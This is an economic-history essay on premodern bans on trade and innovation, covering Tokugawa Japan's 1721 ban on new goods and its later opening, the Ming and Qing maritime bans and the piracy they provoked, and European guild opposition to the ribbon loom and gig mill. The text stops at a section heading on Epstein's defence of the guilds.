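In 1721 the government of the shogun Yoshimune issued what the Japan Patent Office's *A History of System of Industrial Property Rights* calls the "Law for New Items". The Patent Office says the law was meant "to ensure that absolutely no new types of products would be manufactured," and attributes this to a general dislike of new things. As Japanese legal histories usually quote the order, it covered clothing, household goods, books, sweets and other merchandise. Anyone with a compelling reason to make something new had to apply for permission.

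The finances of the warrior class are a better explanation than general dislike of novelty for why officials would write and enforce a ban on new goods. Watanabe's (渡辺, 2003) paper on merchants' associations, *近世日本における商人同業組織の公式化と都市社会構造*, explains that lords and shogun collected their taxes in rice and had to sell it to buy everything else. By the 1720s rice had become cheap relative to other goods. The shogunate tried to control prices to help the warriors, and it began to recognise merchants' associations, which gave it lists of their members. New fabrics and fashionable sweets gave warriors more ways to overspend, so a ban on novelties would have suited the same policy.

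Kinoshita's study of mechanical technology in the Edo period, *江戸期における技術開発* (木下, 2014), also concludes that the ban on new goods was mainly meant to preserve existing economic and institutional arrangements. Historians of engineering and of patents had blamed the ban for the stagnation of Japanese technology, but Kinoshita thinks it may have been less effective than the government hoped.

Later events support that doubt. In 1786 a method of dyeing yarn before weaving it reached Kiryū, a silk town north-west of Edo. According to Tsuchiya (土谷, 2014), in *桐生の仲間組織*, the town's silks then became more sophisticated and the work more specialised. Workers in each new speciality formed associations, most of which operated without ever gaining official recognition. In 1796 the inventor Hosokawa Hanzō published *Karakuri-zui*, whose first volume explains how to make a clock. The Seiko Museum calls it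 reputedly the best series of books on mechanical engineering of its time. Neither example shows that people ignored the order in the 1720s, because both came more than sixty years later and officials may have approved them. But if the rule was still in force, it did not keep new techniques out of a major industry or stop the publication of instructions for building machines. In *The Technological Transformation of Japan*, which Times Higher Education reviewed in 1996, the historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki goes further and stresses the growing importance of innovation under the Tokugawa.

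Yoshimune wanted some new things. In 1720 he relaxed a 1630 ban on Chinese books about Western learning, allowing those that did not promote Christianity. He wanted better astronomy for the calendar and was interested in useful plants and medicines. In 1722 he asked the Dutch for European paintings, and five arrived four years later. According to SamuraiWiki's *1722*, this was the first direct request of its kind by a shogun. Also in 1722, his government set up its first extensive system for censoring publishers. These decisions are consistent if he objected mainly to new things that he had not chosen.

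The books had a lasting effect on scholarship. By 1774 a group of physicians had published a Japanese translation of a Dutch anatomy text, and "Dutch learning" became a recognised field. But Bernhofen and Brown find that very little of this knowledge reached the wider economy. A physician who read about a European machine could not go to see one or hire its builder.

After the shogunate fell, the new Meiji government tried to reward invention. It issued a patent law in 1871 but suspended it a year later because, according to the Patent Office, few people understood it and officials had trouble running it. A lasting law followed in 1885, and the first patent was for rust-preventing paint.

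### What the closure cost

Nearly every country trades, so economists can rarely observe prices in one that doesn't. Japan is an exception because it went from almost no foreign trade to almost free trade within seven years, and its merchants had kept good price records beforehand. Bernhofen and Brown used those records to estimate how much richer Japan would have had to be in 1851–53, while still closed, to afford what it could have consumed if it had been trading.

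Suppose that in closed Japan a bale of silk costs 100 ryō and a bale of cotton cloth costs 50, and that foreigners will trade three bales of cloth for one of silk. At the old prices, Japan would give up 100 ryō worth of silk for 150 ryō worth of cloth, so it seems to gain 50 ryō on each bale of silk it exports. The true gain is probably smaller, because farmers have to make more silk by planting mulberry trees on land that suited other crops better, and each extra bale costs more than the last.

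The general version adds up the same sum over all traded goods. Let p be the prices in the closed economy, and let x be what the country produces and c what it consumes, with a superscript a for the closed economy and f for the trading one. Net imports are T = cᶠ − xᶠ. A closed economy consumes what it makes, so p·cᵃ = p·xᵃ, and the gain from trade is

p·cᶠ − p·cᵃ = p·T − p·(xᵃ − xᶠ).

The last term cannot be negative, because producers in a competitive economy already make whatever is worth most at the prices they face. The first term, net imports valued at the old prices, is therefore the most the country could have gained.

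Bernhofen and Brown used Japan's actual trade between 1868 and 1875 to estimate what it would have traded in 1851–53 had it been open. They found market prices from the closed period for goods that made up 96.5 per cent of exports by value and 61 per cent of imports. For the remaining exports and about another 17.5 per cent of imports, they estimated closed-period prices from later ones.

The remaining imports, about a fifth of the total, were woollens and Western muskets, which Japan did not make while it was closed. Wool was hard to price because the country had no sheep, but some prices are available because the Dutch and Chinese brought in a little. Around 1830 they imported about 230 pieces of woollen cloth and 85 of worsted a year, much of it for uniforms and officials' clothes. Prices were two and a half to almost five times those in Canton, which is roughly what the keenest buyers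 would pay when wool was very scarce. In the first half-year of open trade, Japan imported more than 15,000 pieces of woollens.

The estimated gain from opening to trade was at most 8 to 9 per cent of national income. J. Richard Huber had earlier estimated a gain of as much as 65 per cent, but he looked mainly at how far prices moved and took too little account of how much people traded. In *Gains from trade* (2017), Bernhofen and Brown put the gain in the early years after the opening at about 7 per cent. A modern economy growing by 2 per cent a year gains as much in about four years.

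The loss of trade, such as exchanging silk for cloth, did not by itself keep Japan desperately poor. But Bernhofen and Brown's estimate leaves out what Japan lost by not learning foreign production methods. They chose the years up to 1875 partly because Japan had not yet begun to import those methods on a large scale, which would have confused the comparison. In the 1850s Japanese workers still spun cotton by hand, and ironworkers used small-batch methods that resembled those of fifteenth-century Europe. Meanwhile, between the 1780s and 1840, innovations in the industrialising countries had cut the real price of cotton cloth and yarn by three-quarters and of iron by three-fifths. The yearly loss from staying closed was probably much lower in 1700, when there were no factories to buy from, and it rose because of changes abroad that the shogunate could not control.

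### From the order of 1825 to the treaties

Those changes also produced better warships. Russian, British and American vessels began to appear off Japan more often, and in 1824 British whalers landed to look for food. The shogunate responded with an order, given in Macmillan's *An Edict of Expulsion, 1825*, that everyone on hand fire on any foreign ship approaching the coast and drive it off. They did not have to chase a ship that made for the open sea. In 1837 shore batteries fired on an unarmed American ship, the *Morrison*, which was trying to bring home seven Japanese castaways.

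The shogunate's order to fire on foreign ships was dangerous because it could draw return fire. In 1842, after hearing how badly Britain had beaten China in the First Opium War, the shogunate withdrew the order and told coastal officials to give foreign ships fuel, water and food before sending them away. It kept the ban on trade. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived near Edo with four warships, two of them steamers, and a letter asking Japan to establish relations with the United States. He returned early the next year with a larger squadron. The treaty of 1854 opened two ports to American ships for supplies, promised help to shipwrecked sailors and allowed for an American consul.

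The first consul, Townsend Harris, negotiated the 1858 treaty that ended the ban on general trade. The treaty took effect on 4 July 1859. Bernhofen and Brown list the few restrictions Japan kept: foreigners could trade only at certain ports and could not import opium, Japan would export no raw copper, and it could restrict rice exports. Import duties averaged 2 to 3.5 per cent by 1866. Officials kept trying to limit sales of raw silk, the most valuable export, until further Western pressure stopped them.

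### The race to rearm

Some domains had begun to modernise before Perry came. Saga, whose lord shared the duty of guarding Nagasaki, built a furnace from a Dutch manual in 1850 and was soon casting iron cannon. After Perry's first visit, the shogunate ordered guns from Saga for new forts in Edo bay and began building its own furnace. It also lifted Iemitsu's ban on large ships, so lords could buy or build them.

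At first the lords armed themselves against foreigners. In 1863 Chōshū, the domain ruled from Hagi, fired on Western ships in the strait of Shimonoseki, and British warships bombarded Satsuma's capital after a quarrel over the killing of an Englishman. A fleet from four Western countries destroyed Chōshū's batteries in 1864. Bernhofen and Brown quote a British consul who thought this must have convinced every reasonable person in Japan of the "utter folly" of resisting by force.

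The Chōshū domain stopped fighting foreigners but kept buying their weapons. In 1865 it bought about 7,000 rifles through a Scottish merchant in Nagasaki, with Satsuma posing as the buyer because the shogunate had forbidden sales to Chōshū. The shogunate was also rearming, with French instructors and a dockyard at Yokosuka under a French engineer. It sent an army against Chōshū in 1866, but the domain's riflemen defeated the shogunate's troops. The last shogun gave up his office in November 1867, and forces led by Satsuma and Chōshū beat his troops outside Kyoto two months later.

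### Was outside force enough?

Strains within the closed trade system also contributed to Japan's opening. Nakamura (中村, 1978), in *長崎会所天保改革期の諸問題*, agrees that foreign pressure was the direct cause but argues that historians should not overlook the growing strains in the Nagasaki trade monopoly. From 1835 the shogunate tightened its control of the office that ran the monopoly, first sending inspectors and then stationing finance officials there. These reforms partly restored the office's finances, so the monopoly does not seem to have been about to collapse on its own.

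Rivalry among the domains did not open Japan's ports. The shogunate signed the treaty of 1858 before any domain had the weapons or allies to overthrow it. Its most aggressive domestic opponents wanted the closure restored, and they attacked the shogunate for signing without the emperor's consent. Bernhofen and Brown judge that both the opening and its terms were effectively beyond Japan's control. The evidence from the 1850s indicates that outside force was enough to end the freeze on trade.

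The forced opening of Japan's ports was probably not enough to bring down the shogunate, since China had to open its ports in 1842 and its ruling dynasty survived until 1912. But in Japan, foreigners sold modern rifles to rival lords who already had their own territories, taxes and soldiers. A lord who kept using matchlocks now risked defeat by his neighbours, a risk the old controls had largely prevented. Even the domains that demanded a return to the closure were breaking its rules. Chōshū smuggled five young men to Britain to study in 1863, the same year it fired on foreign ships, and Satsuma sent a larger party in 1865. The shogunate legalised travel abroad in 1866.

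## The Ming bans on private sea trade

The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, forbade its subjects to sail abroad more than 250 years before the Tokugawa shogunate did the same in Japan. The ban remained law for almost two centuries, and no foreign navy forced the court to lift it. Most of the people who broke it were Chinese, and some worked for the government.

### The order of 1371

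In the last lunar month of 1371 the dynasty's founder, the Hongwu emperor, told his commander in the coastal province of Zhejiang to "continue prohibiting" private voyages. *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450* (Siu 2022), a thesis based on court records, identifies this as the earliest such order in the Ming sources. The word "continue" implies that some ban was already in force, and some historians date it from 1368. The court issued about 60 more orders repeating or clarifying the ban before 1567. Officials had no short name for the policy until about 1521, when one of them called it *haijin*, or "sea ban".

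The orders also barred subjects from exporting weapons, horses, farm cattle, coins, cloth or silk, and in 1390 the emperor added gold and silver to the list. From 1404 subjects could not own or build seagoing ships. The court also banned coastal fishing between 1384 and 1437. Anyone who went abroad and leaked information to foreigners faced execution. But shipping goods along the coast was legal, and for most of the dynasty people could sell foreign products inside China. The ban therefore barred merchants from buying from foreign suppliers but did little to reduce demand for foreign goods.

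Earlier dynasties had let merchants trade overseas and taxed them. The Ming court replaced this with tribute trade, which Zurndorfer (2023) describes in *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia*. A foreign ruler sent envoys with exotic goods for the emperor, who gave them presents in return. Ming officials could then buy from the rest of the cargo at prices they set, and merchants who had come with the envoys could sell to Chinese merchants through government brokers. Missions from Southeast Asia had to land at Guangzhou, those from the Ryukyu kingdom at Quanzhou, and those from Japan and Korea at Ningbo. Foreigners whose rulers sent no tribute could not legally trade with China, and Chinese merchants could not legally go abroad to trade with them.

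Ryukyu soon became the main carrier in this system. Raiders from Kyushu, in southern Japan, used its harbour at Naha, and in 1372 the emperor made the kingdom a tributary. He hoped the raiders would find it more profitable to bring Naha the sulphur and horses his army needed than to plunder the Chinese coast. The Ming court also gave Ryukyu money to buy Chinese silk and ceramics, which Ryukyuan ships took to Southeast Asia, returning with pepper, ivory and scented woods for the emperor. Chinese merchants could be put to death for the same trade. The arrangement worked for several decades, and raids on the Chinese coast subsided.

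### What the ban was for

Piracy is the most obvious explanation for the ban. Raiders from Japan had been stealing grain and kidnapping people along the northern coast since the last years of the previous dynasty, and Zurndorfer presents the order of 1371 as the emperor's response. The emperor also feared the remaining supporters of Zhang Shicheng and Fang Guozhen, two warlords he had defeated whose power had been on the coast. Keeping everyone ashore made it harder for rebels and pirates to find ships, supplies and recruits.

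Another explanation is that the ban suited the kind of country the emperor wanted. He came from an inland region, disliked commerce and distrusted foreigners. According to Zurndorfer, he hoped to recreate the self-sufficient villages that early Confucian thinkers had imagined, and to shrink or even abolish the market economy. He banned gold and silver as money and issued paper notes that nobody could exchange for metal. Stopping private voyages would have helped keep metal in the country while he tried to establish the notes.

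Siu argues that the Ming court banned private sea trade partly to keep the profits for itself, whereas most historians have treated the ban as a sacrifice of trade for some other goal. Earlier governments had taxed merchants, but the Ming government did the trading itself. As the only legal exporter, it could keep the price of Chinese goods high abroad by limiting supply, and as the main importer of pepper, it could do something similar at home. Private traders would have undercut it in both markets. Siu also finds that the court worried less about pirates than about unpredictable foreign states, and that it used the ban to register the coastal population and bring its own commanders under civilian control.

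Siu's evidence comes from court debates, where officials had to persuade one another, so it is probably a better guide to their aims than a public edict. But the argument about profit best fits the early decades, when the state traded on a large scale. It does not explain why later emperors kept the ban for more than a century after the state had largely stopped sending ships abroad.

The ban was therefore only partly an attempt to preserve a way of life. It also protected the throne's control over foreign contact, and that motive lasted longer than the founder's plans for the villages. People on the south-eastern coast had lived by sea trade for centuries, and he was asking them to give that up for a settled farming life that came largely from books. By the early sixteenth century, long-distance markets connected the coast with the interior, and people increasingly paid in silver. The village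 economy that the ban was supposed to protect had largely gone, but the ban was still law.

### The court's own voyages

Popular accounts often confuse the ban with the end of the Ming court's voyages. Between 1405 and 1433 the eunuch admiral Zheng He led seven fleets, at the court's expense, to Southeast Asia, India and eventually East Africa. The court then stopped sending them, and many writers describe this as the moment China withdrew from the sea.

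By 1433 the ban on private voyages was more than sixty years old. The Yongle emperor, who launched Zheng He's voyages, enforced the ban strictly. He issued an order against private seagoing ships in 1404, the year before Zheng He first sailed. The two policies were consistent if the court wanted foreign trade for itself, because private merchants would have competed with its fleets.

The voyages ended because of a quarrel over money. The emperor paid for the fleets from the treasury, but his eunuchs kept control of the goods that came back, so the officials who had to raise the funds saw little of the profit. Siu traces the decline of the court's trading system to this competition for revenue. The officials won it after 1435, when a boy of eight came to the throne and they could govern in his name. They cancelled further voyages and broke up or converted the ships. This was a spending decision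 rather than a freeze, and the court slightly loosened the rules for everyone else by allowing coastal fishing again in 1437.

### Smugglers and officials

Smugglers could use fishing licences as cover. From the late 1430s the court began to uncover smuggling gangs, many of which included local officials or military officers. The dynasty's founder had set up coastal garrisons to suppress smuggling and piracy, but Zurndorfer notes that their commanders tended to join in. Rich coastal families invested in illegal cargoes and protected the crews. Contemporaries called such people "pirates in caps and gowns", after the dress of scholars and officials.

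Provincial governments had their own reasons to be lenient. In 1509 officials at Guangzhou, who needed money for defence, got permission to relax some restrictions and charge a duty of 20 per cent on incoming cargo. The first Portuguese expedition arrived in 1517. Later expeditions behaved so badly that Ming forces drove the Portuguese out in 1522. In 1523 two rival Japanese missions fought each other at Ningbo and pillaged the city, and the court banned the Japanese as well. Traders of both nations kept trading at Shuangyu, an island near Ningbo, where Chinese smugglers brought them silk and porcelain.

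These smugglers became much richer after miners found large deposits of silver in Japan in the 1530s. China needed silver for money, and Japanese lords wanted Chinese silk. Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, report that in the 1580s, after the ban, 50 kilograms of raw silk cost 100 ounces of silver near the mouth of the Yangzi and sold for 500 in the Philippines. While trade was still illegal, a merchant who evaded the ban probably did at least as well, because the law deterred many of his competitors.

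The ban was law for 196 years, but it seems to have worked best in the first sixty or seventy, when the state had a strong navy and its own trade to protect. After that, officials mostly tolerated private trade until the mid-sixteenth century.

### The crackdown

In the late 1540s, as violence among the smugglers grew, the court put an official named Zhu Wan in charge of coastal defence. He destroyed Shuangyu in 1548. According to Kung and Ma, Ming forces scuttled more than 1,200 illegal boats and killed hundreds of smugglers in 1548 and 1549. But Zhu Wan had also cut off the income of powerful local families, who turned against him. He lost the court's support and killed himself.

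The court continued the ban without him, and new rules in 1550 prescribed death for anyone who built a large junk and sold it to foreigners, or who shipped silk abroad. Coastal authorities also organised households into groups of ten and threatened to execute all ten if a member of one dealt with smugglers. A Chinese villager who kept quiet about his neighbour's silk could therefore lose his family, whereas Japanese villagers usually risked nothing by keeping quiet about a neighbour's hidden gun. How often officials carried out the threat is unknown, because no systematic record of the punishments exists.

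Patrols now stopped merchants on the offshore islands from landing to buy goods. Many of these merchants already had ships, guns and large crews, and some began to seize the goods they could no longer buy. The best known was Wang Zhi, who ran a fleet of several hundred ships from islands off western Japan. One estimate puts his force at more than 100,000 men, which is hard to believe. He had been popular in the 1540s, and some parents offered him their children, hoping they would do well in his service. In the 1550s his followers raided the richest part of China, around Hangzhou, Suzhou and Nanjing.

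Wang Zhi told the authorities that the raids would stop if they reopened the customs houses in Zhejiang and let people trade with Japan. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but some officials agreed with him. Kung and Ma quote a governor of Fujian, the province south of Zhejiang, who observed that "when the market is closed merchants become pirates". Wang Zhi gave himself up in 1557 after a Ming commander raised the possibility of a pardon. The court had him beheaded about two years later, but the raids continued.

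### The Portuguese at Macao

While Chinese merchants risked execution, the Portuguese obtained much of the trade between China and Japan. In the early 1550s a Portuguese merchant, Leonel de Sousa, negotiated with Wang Bo, the official responsible for coastal surveillance in Guangdong, the province around Guangzhou. Under the terms Zurndorfer describes, the Portuguese would pay 20 per cent duty, plus 500 ounces of silver a year to whoever held Wang Bo's post. Since the court still banned them from China, they would say they came from Siam, which paid tribute. They settled at Macao in 1557, and each year a large ship took Chinese silk from there to Japan and came back with silver.

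Historians disagree about whether anyone let the Portuguese in. Fujita Toyohachi thought Guangdong officials did so in quiet defiance of the court, while Dai Yixuan argued vehemently that the Portuguese moved in without anyone's permission (Fujitani 2022, *The Viceroy and the Portuguese*). Either way, the ban had created an opening for an outside rival. Neither Chinese nor Japanese ships could legally sail to the other's country, so a third party could charge both sides for carrying the goods.

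### Did the ban cause the piracy?

Kung and Ma tested whether strict enforcement of the ban led to the raids. They counted the attacks on each of China's 33 coastal prefectures, districts that ranked between a county and a province, in every year from 1371 to 1640. Their main source was the *Ming shilu*, the court's official chronicle. For nearly two centuries, pirates attacked the coast about once a year. Between 1550 and 1567 they attacked more than 30 times a year and hit over two-thirds of the prefectures. More than 80 per cent of the pirates were Chinese, although contemporaries called them *wokou*, or Japanese pirates.

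If merchants had turned to raiding because they could no longer buy goods, they should have gone where the best goods were. Silk was the most sought-after export. Kung and Ma therefore compared the 11 prefectures in which the court had a silk bureau, a sign of a strong local industry, with the 22 that had none. In simplified form, their equation is

attacks = β₁(silk × after 1550) + β₂(silk × after 1567) + prefecture effect + year effect + controls.

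The prefecture effect controls for permanent features of a place, such as a good harbour, and the year effect controls for anything that affected the whole coast in a given year. The coefficient β₁ then measures how much more attacks rose in silk prefectures than elsewhere after 1550, and β₂ measures how much that gap changed after the court legalised trade. The regression also controls for famine, population density, naval garrisons and the number of offshore islands.

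The estimates were 1.308 for β₁ and −1.307 for β₂, so a gap opened during the strict period and closed completely afterwards. Kung and Ma describe the rise in attacks as 1.3 times greater where trade potential was higher, which is easy to misread as a ratio. The dependent variable is the number of attacks, so the figure means that the annual number of attacks rose by about 1.3 more in a silk prefecture than in another prefecture. If there were 30 attacks a year in all, each silk prefecture would have had about 1.8 and each of the others about 0.5, a ratio of nearly four to one.

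They repeated the comparison in several ways:

| Comparison | Extra attacks a year after 1550 | Change after 1567 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefectures with and without a silk bureau | 1.31 | −1.31 |
| Prefectures with and without a foreign-trade port before the Ming | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Silk bureaus, with attacks taken from a history published in 1934 | 1.49 | −1.51 |
| Silk bureaus, 1522–72 only | 1.35 | −1.41 |
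| Silk bureaus, predicted from soil | 2.57 to 3.09 | −2.52 to −3.12 |

The result for the shorter period does not depend on comparing rulers with different attitudes to trade, because one emperor reigned from 1522 until just before the ban ended. By 1550, European merchants were already active in Asia and Japan was already in the middle of its civil wars, so neither was a new shock.

Kung and Ma also used soil to check whether pirates attacked silk towns simply because they were rich. Silkworms eat mulberry leaves, which wilt too quickly to travel far, and mulberry trees grow best on loam. Kung and Ma therefore used the share of loam in each prefecture to predict where the silk industry would be, since pirates had no reason to care about soil. Loam is also good for wheat and other crops, which could make a place rich without silk, so they allowed for crop suitability and grain taxes. The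 estimated effect roughly doubled. They think this is because a silk bureau is a crude measure of trade potential, but it could also mean that loam was linked with something else that attracted pirates.

The study found that the extra attacks fell on silk prefectures, began around 1551 and faded at the end of the 1560s, which a general decline in order along the coast would not easily explain. Location may still explain part of the pattern. The silk prefectures were concentrated around the lower Yangzi and in Fujian, close to the smugglers' islands and to the sea routes from Japan, where the pirates had safe harbours and a growing supply of silver. Guangdong had few attacks, which Kung and Ma attribute to its smaller silk output, but from about 1554 its officials were also letting foreigners trade there. This trade fits the idea that closing the market caused the raids, though it means silk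 was not the only difference between the provinces.

The data give the dates of strict enforcement but do not measure enforcement itself, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the executions, the patrols and the loss of Shuangyu. It also cannot show how much of the total rise in piracy the crackdown caused, because the year effects remove any rise common to all the prefectures. The evidence on how the piracy ended is weaker still. Generals such as Qi Jiguang had beaten several of the largest bands in Zhejiang and Fujian before 1567, so their victories probably explain some of the calm that followed.

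### The opening of 1567

The Jiajing emperor, who had reigned since the early 1520s, died at the beginning of 1567. His successor quickly legalised private voyages for licensed merchants, but Japan, the most profitable destination, was still forbidden. Even so, the partial opening changed trade across the region. By the 1580s Chinese silk brought in more than 90 per cent of customs revenue at Manila, the Spanish port in the Philippines. The licensing system broke down in the 1620s, as the dynasty weakened.

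The usual account is that pressure from the coast forced the court to relax the ban. Kung and Ma broadly agree, noting that local officials had repeatedly petitioned for a relaxation and that the court softened once it understood how badly the raids had impoverished coastal towns. A shortage of money may have mattered too. In 1552 the Ministry of Revenue reported that the government was spending nearly six million ounces of silver a year and taking in less than half that.

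Lim (2013), in *From Haijin to Kaihai* (*kaihai* means "open seas"), argues that the change of policy was the last of a series of steps by which the Jiajing emperor's court looked for a workable way to end the piracy and allow some private trade. In Lim's view, the court did not capitulate, and demands from the coast mattered less than the court's willingness to accept, on its own terms, what was already happening there.

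The terms of the opening support Lim's argument. A court that had surrendered would hardly have kept the ban on Japan, which Wang Zhi had most wanted lifted. The court had also taken earlier steps during the worst years of the raids. Siu lists edicts of 1556, 1558 and 1560 confirming that people could fish and carry goods along the coast. The timing fits Lim's argument less well, because the decisive step came only after the emperor had died. The court probably chose the terms, but it is doubtful that it would have made the change at all if seventeen years of strict enforcement had kept the coast peaceful.

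### The Qing evacuation of the coast

A century later the Qing dynasty tried a much harsher method. Its Manchu rulers took Beijing in 1644 but needed decades to subdue the south-east. Their most dangerous opponent there was Zheng Chenggong, known to Europeans as Koxinga, a Ming loyalist whose family had made its fortune in sea trade. In 1659 his fleet carried an army up the Yangzi to Nanjing. The Qing had banned private voyages in 1656, but people on the coast were still selling him food, timber and silk. In 1661 the court ordered everyone living near the sea to move inland, usually by 30 to 50 *li* (roughly 15 to 30 kilometres).

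The court meant the order to starve an enemy rather than preserve a way of life, and it ended the way of life of the fishing and trading villages. Fujian and Guangdong suffered most. Soldiers burned houses and boats, marked the new boundary with ditches and watchtowers, and killed people they caught beyond it. Many families had only days to leave and received no replacement land. Nobody knows how many died of hunger and disease. In Xin'an, the county that then included Hong Kong, about 16,000 people reportedly had to leave, and only 1,648 came back when the court first let them.

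This freeze changed what most people did as soon as soldiers arrived, unlike the Ming ban for much of its existence. It was less successful against the Zheng family. Koxinga took Taiwan from the Dutch in 1662 and settled his soldiers there as farmers. Smugglers bribed guards to let goods through the boundary. Because other Chinese merchants could not sail, the family's ships had less competition in the trade with Japan.

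Senior officials in Guangdong pleaded for the evacuated families, and the court let people there begin to return in 1669. It evacuated parts of the Fujian coast again in the late 1670s, after Koxinga's son had landed troops on the mainland. In 1683 a Qing fleet defeated the navy of Koxinga's family, and Taiwan surrendered. The court then reopened the coast, and in 1684 it legalised private sea trade and set up customs houses to tax it.

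## European guilds and the machines they opposed

A craft guild was an association of people in one trade who held the sole legal right to practise it in a particular place. Through a guild, a few dozen ribbon-makers might try to keep a machine out of their town. Guilds existed across much of Europe by the thirteenth century, and Austria, Spain and many German states kept them until the 1860s or later. Guilds accepted many new techniques, and their members invented some, but craftsmen fought hard against the ribbon loom, which wove many ribbons at once, and the gig mill, which finished woollen cloth.

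### Masters, searchers and rulers

A boy usually entered a guild trade as an apprentice and spent several years working for a master for little or no pay. He might then work for wages as a journeyman, but only a master could run a shop. According to *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014), a weavers' guild gave its masters the exclusive right to weave and sell certain cloths, buy wool and yarn, and use looms.

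Guild masters headed 50 to 60 per cent of households in sixteenth-century London and Augsburg, but at most 20 per cent in Paris, Florence or Turin. Most guilds shut out women (except masters' widows), Jews, migrants and anyone who could not pay the entrance fee. In the sixteenth century, the Paris grocers' guild charged a journeyman about nine years' wages to become a master. Guilds therefore mainly protected their masters' way of life, and everyone else in town paid for it through higher prices.

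Guild officers called searchers inspected workshops, and public courts punished offenders. In 1669 a German town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's annual wage for letting a female servant weave. In 1742 another court jailed a villager's wife for selling nails from elsewhere. Customers could also undermine a guild from inside the community. In 1662 a court in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild.

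Such cases are weak evidence of how many people escaped. *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (Epstein 1998) gives some reasons to think that many did. When London had nearly half a million people, its coopers (barrel-makers) inspected no more than 30 workplaces every three months. In Vienna in 1736, only 32 per cent of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. But a rule can cost people a great deal even if they often break it. Ogilvie notes that in 1706 unlicensed wigmakers in Paris were paying guild officials bribes worth one or two years of a journeyman's wages. They are unlikely to have paid that much if the guild had been harmless.

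A guild could discipline its own members, but it needed a town council or a ruler to close an outsider's shop. In return, it offered gifts, loans, political support and help collecting taxes. One German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings on lobbying and outside disputes every year from 1598 to 1760. In 1776 the French finance minister Turgot told the king that the guilds' quarrels were "one of the most abundant sources of profits" for people at the palace. According to Ogilvie, customers lost more in total than masters and officials gained, but each customer lost too little to make a campaign worthwhile.

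Many masters believed that the amount of work was limited. A Catalan writer of the fourteenth century imagined a shoemaker whose new tools let him make 70 shoes a day while others made 20, and predicted that this would ruin 100 or 200 shoemakers. One such shoemaker would displace only two or three others, so the writer must have expected many shoemakers to copy him.

### The ribbon loom

A weaver at an ordinary loom made one ribbon at a time. The ribbon loom, also called the Dutch loom, engine loom or ribbon mill, wove several side by side, each with its own shuttle. In seventeenth-century London it was up to eight times as productive as the hand loom.

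The city of Danzig, now Gdańsk, suppressed the loom around 1579. According to an often-repeated story, the council feared the machine would put too many people out of work and had its inventor secretly strangled or drowned. The story is doubtful. It appeared in an Italian book of the 1630s, about half a century after the supposed murder, and Epstein mentions the suppression but no killing.

The loom spread elsewhere despite Danzig's ban. It was patented in Holland in 1604, the same year that Leiden's city government refused the guilds' request for a ban. *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2018) explains that the city feared ribbon-making would move to nearby Delft, where guilds were weaker. The loom reached London around 1614. Silk dealers, wholesalers and some master weavers brought it in, while the small masters and journeymen of the Weavers'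 Company, the city's weaving guild, fought it. A rich master could buy the loom and hire people to work it, but a poor one had only his skill to sell. This divided the guild, and some of its leading members defected by adopting the loom.

In Germany the loom's opponents appealed to the emperor. Histories usually say that imperial edicts banned the loom in 1685 and again in 1719 throughout the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of several hundred mostly German territories. Emperors had to rely on local rulers and city councils to enforce their orders, and the second edict suggests that the first had not worked well. The argument was still going on in 1720, when a tract on mill looms appeared in Augsburg in support of the ribbon-makers' craft. A copy survives in the Landesarchiv Baden-Württemberg, in a bundle of papers on craft affairs (*Handwerkssachen*).

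A ban on the loom at home would have helped the ribbon-makers little if shops could still sell ribbons woven on it abroad. Ogilvie reports that most European governments also blocked imports of cheap ribbons from the Netherlands and from Basel, a Swiss city outside the emperor's authority.

Refugees from the Netherlands and France started Basel's ribbon industry in the early seventeenth century. According to the Historisches Museum Basel, Basel's weavers gained an edge over their French competitors only around 1670, when they reconstructed a multi-ribbon loom from Haarlem. The museum credits the design to the wool weaver Emanuel Hoffmann, but he cannot have invented the general type, which the Dutch had already used for more than sixty years. Country weavers worked Basel's looms in their cottages. Every territory that banned the loom removed a possible competitor for them, but Basel also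 lost customers because of the import bans.

German rulers eventually changed their minds. Around the middle of the eighteenth century, the Prussian crown let ribbon-makers throughout its lands set up Swiss-style mill looms beside their ordinary ones. It also ordered guilds not to hold such work against journeymen and apprentices, which implies that they had been doing so. A 1765 file in the state archive of Saxony-Anhalt, *Aufhebung des Verbots über Nutzung der Band- und Schnurmühlen*, concerns the lifting of a ban on ribbon and cord mills. It also deals with a ban on buying foreign goods for use at home. Local ribbon-makers probably needed such protection, because their foreign competitors had used the machine for generations.

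Parts of Germany formally banned the loom for about eighty years, but the ban kept it out of only some workshops, while the Dutch, the English and the Swiss went on using it. The guilds may even have helped the loom spread. Ulrich Pfister, in a chapter of Epstein and Prak's (2008) *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800*, observes that its spread depended on skills that guilds had passed on, even where their members resisted the loom.

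### The gig mill

Woollen cloth comes off the loom rough. In eighteenth-century England, shearers raised its surface fibres by hand with teasels, which are prickly seed heads, and then cut the fibres level with heavy shears. The gig mill raised the fibres with teasels mounted on a turning cylinder. Shearers were among the best-paid workers in the woollen industry and had one of its strongest organisations.

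Desmet and colleagues draw on the historian Adrian Randall for their account of the gig mill in the West of England. Shearers there kept the machine out of general use for nearly two decades through legal appeals, strikes and violence. They were weakest in Gloucester, where they had already used it on fine cloth and were reluctant to use violence. In 1794 Gloucester mill owners became the first to use it on rough cloth. Shearers in Wiltshire and Somerset were more willing to attack mills, so owners in those counties held back. But Gloucester's mills could now finish cloth more cheaply, and as work moved to them, shearers in the other two counties stopped resisting.

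The Gloucester mill owners were outside rivals, and the Wiltshire shearers could not have stopped them, however disciplined they were. The shearers were also losing some of their power at home, because their strikes worked poorly against large employers, who could afford to hire guards and fortify their mills. Desmet and colleagues call the shearers' organisation a guild, but a body of employees that strikes against mill owners is closer to a trade union.

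The state of trade also affected resistance. In the same region, opposition to the scribbling machine, which prepared wool for spinning, ended in 1795 after a boom. Epstein found that guilds in general were most likely to obstruct new methods in a slump, when town councils also wanted to prevent unrest and stop unemployed craftsmen from leaving.

### Epstein's defence of the guilds

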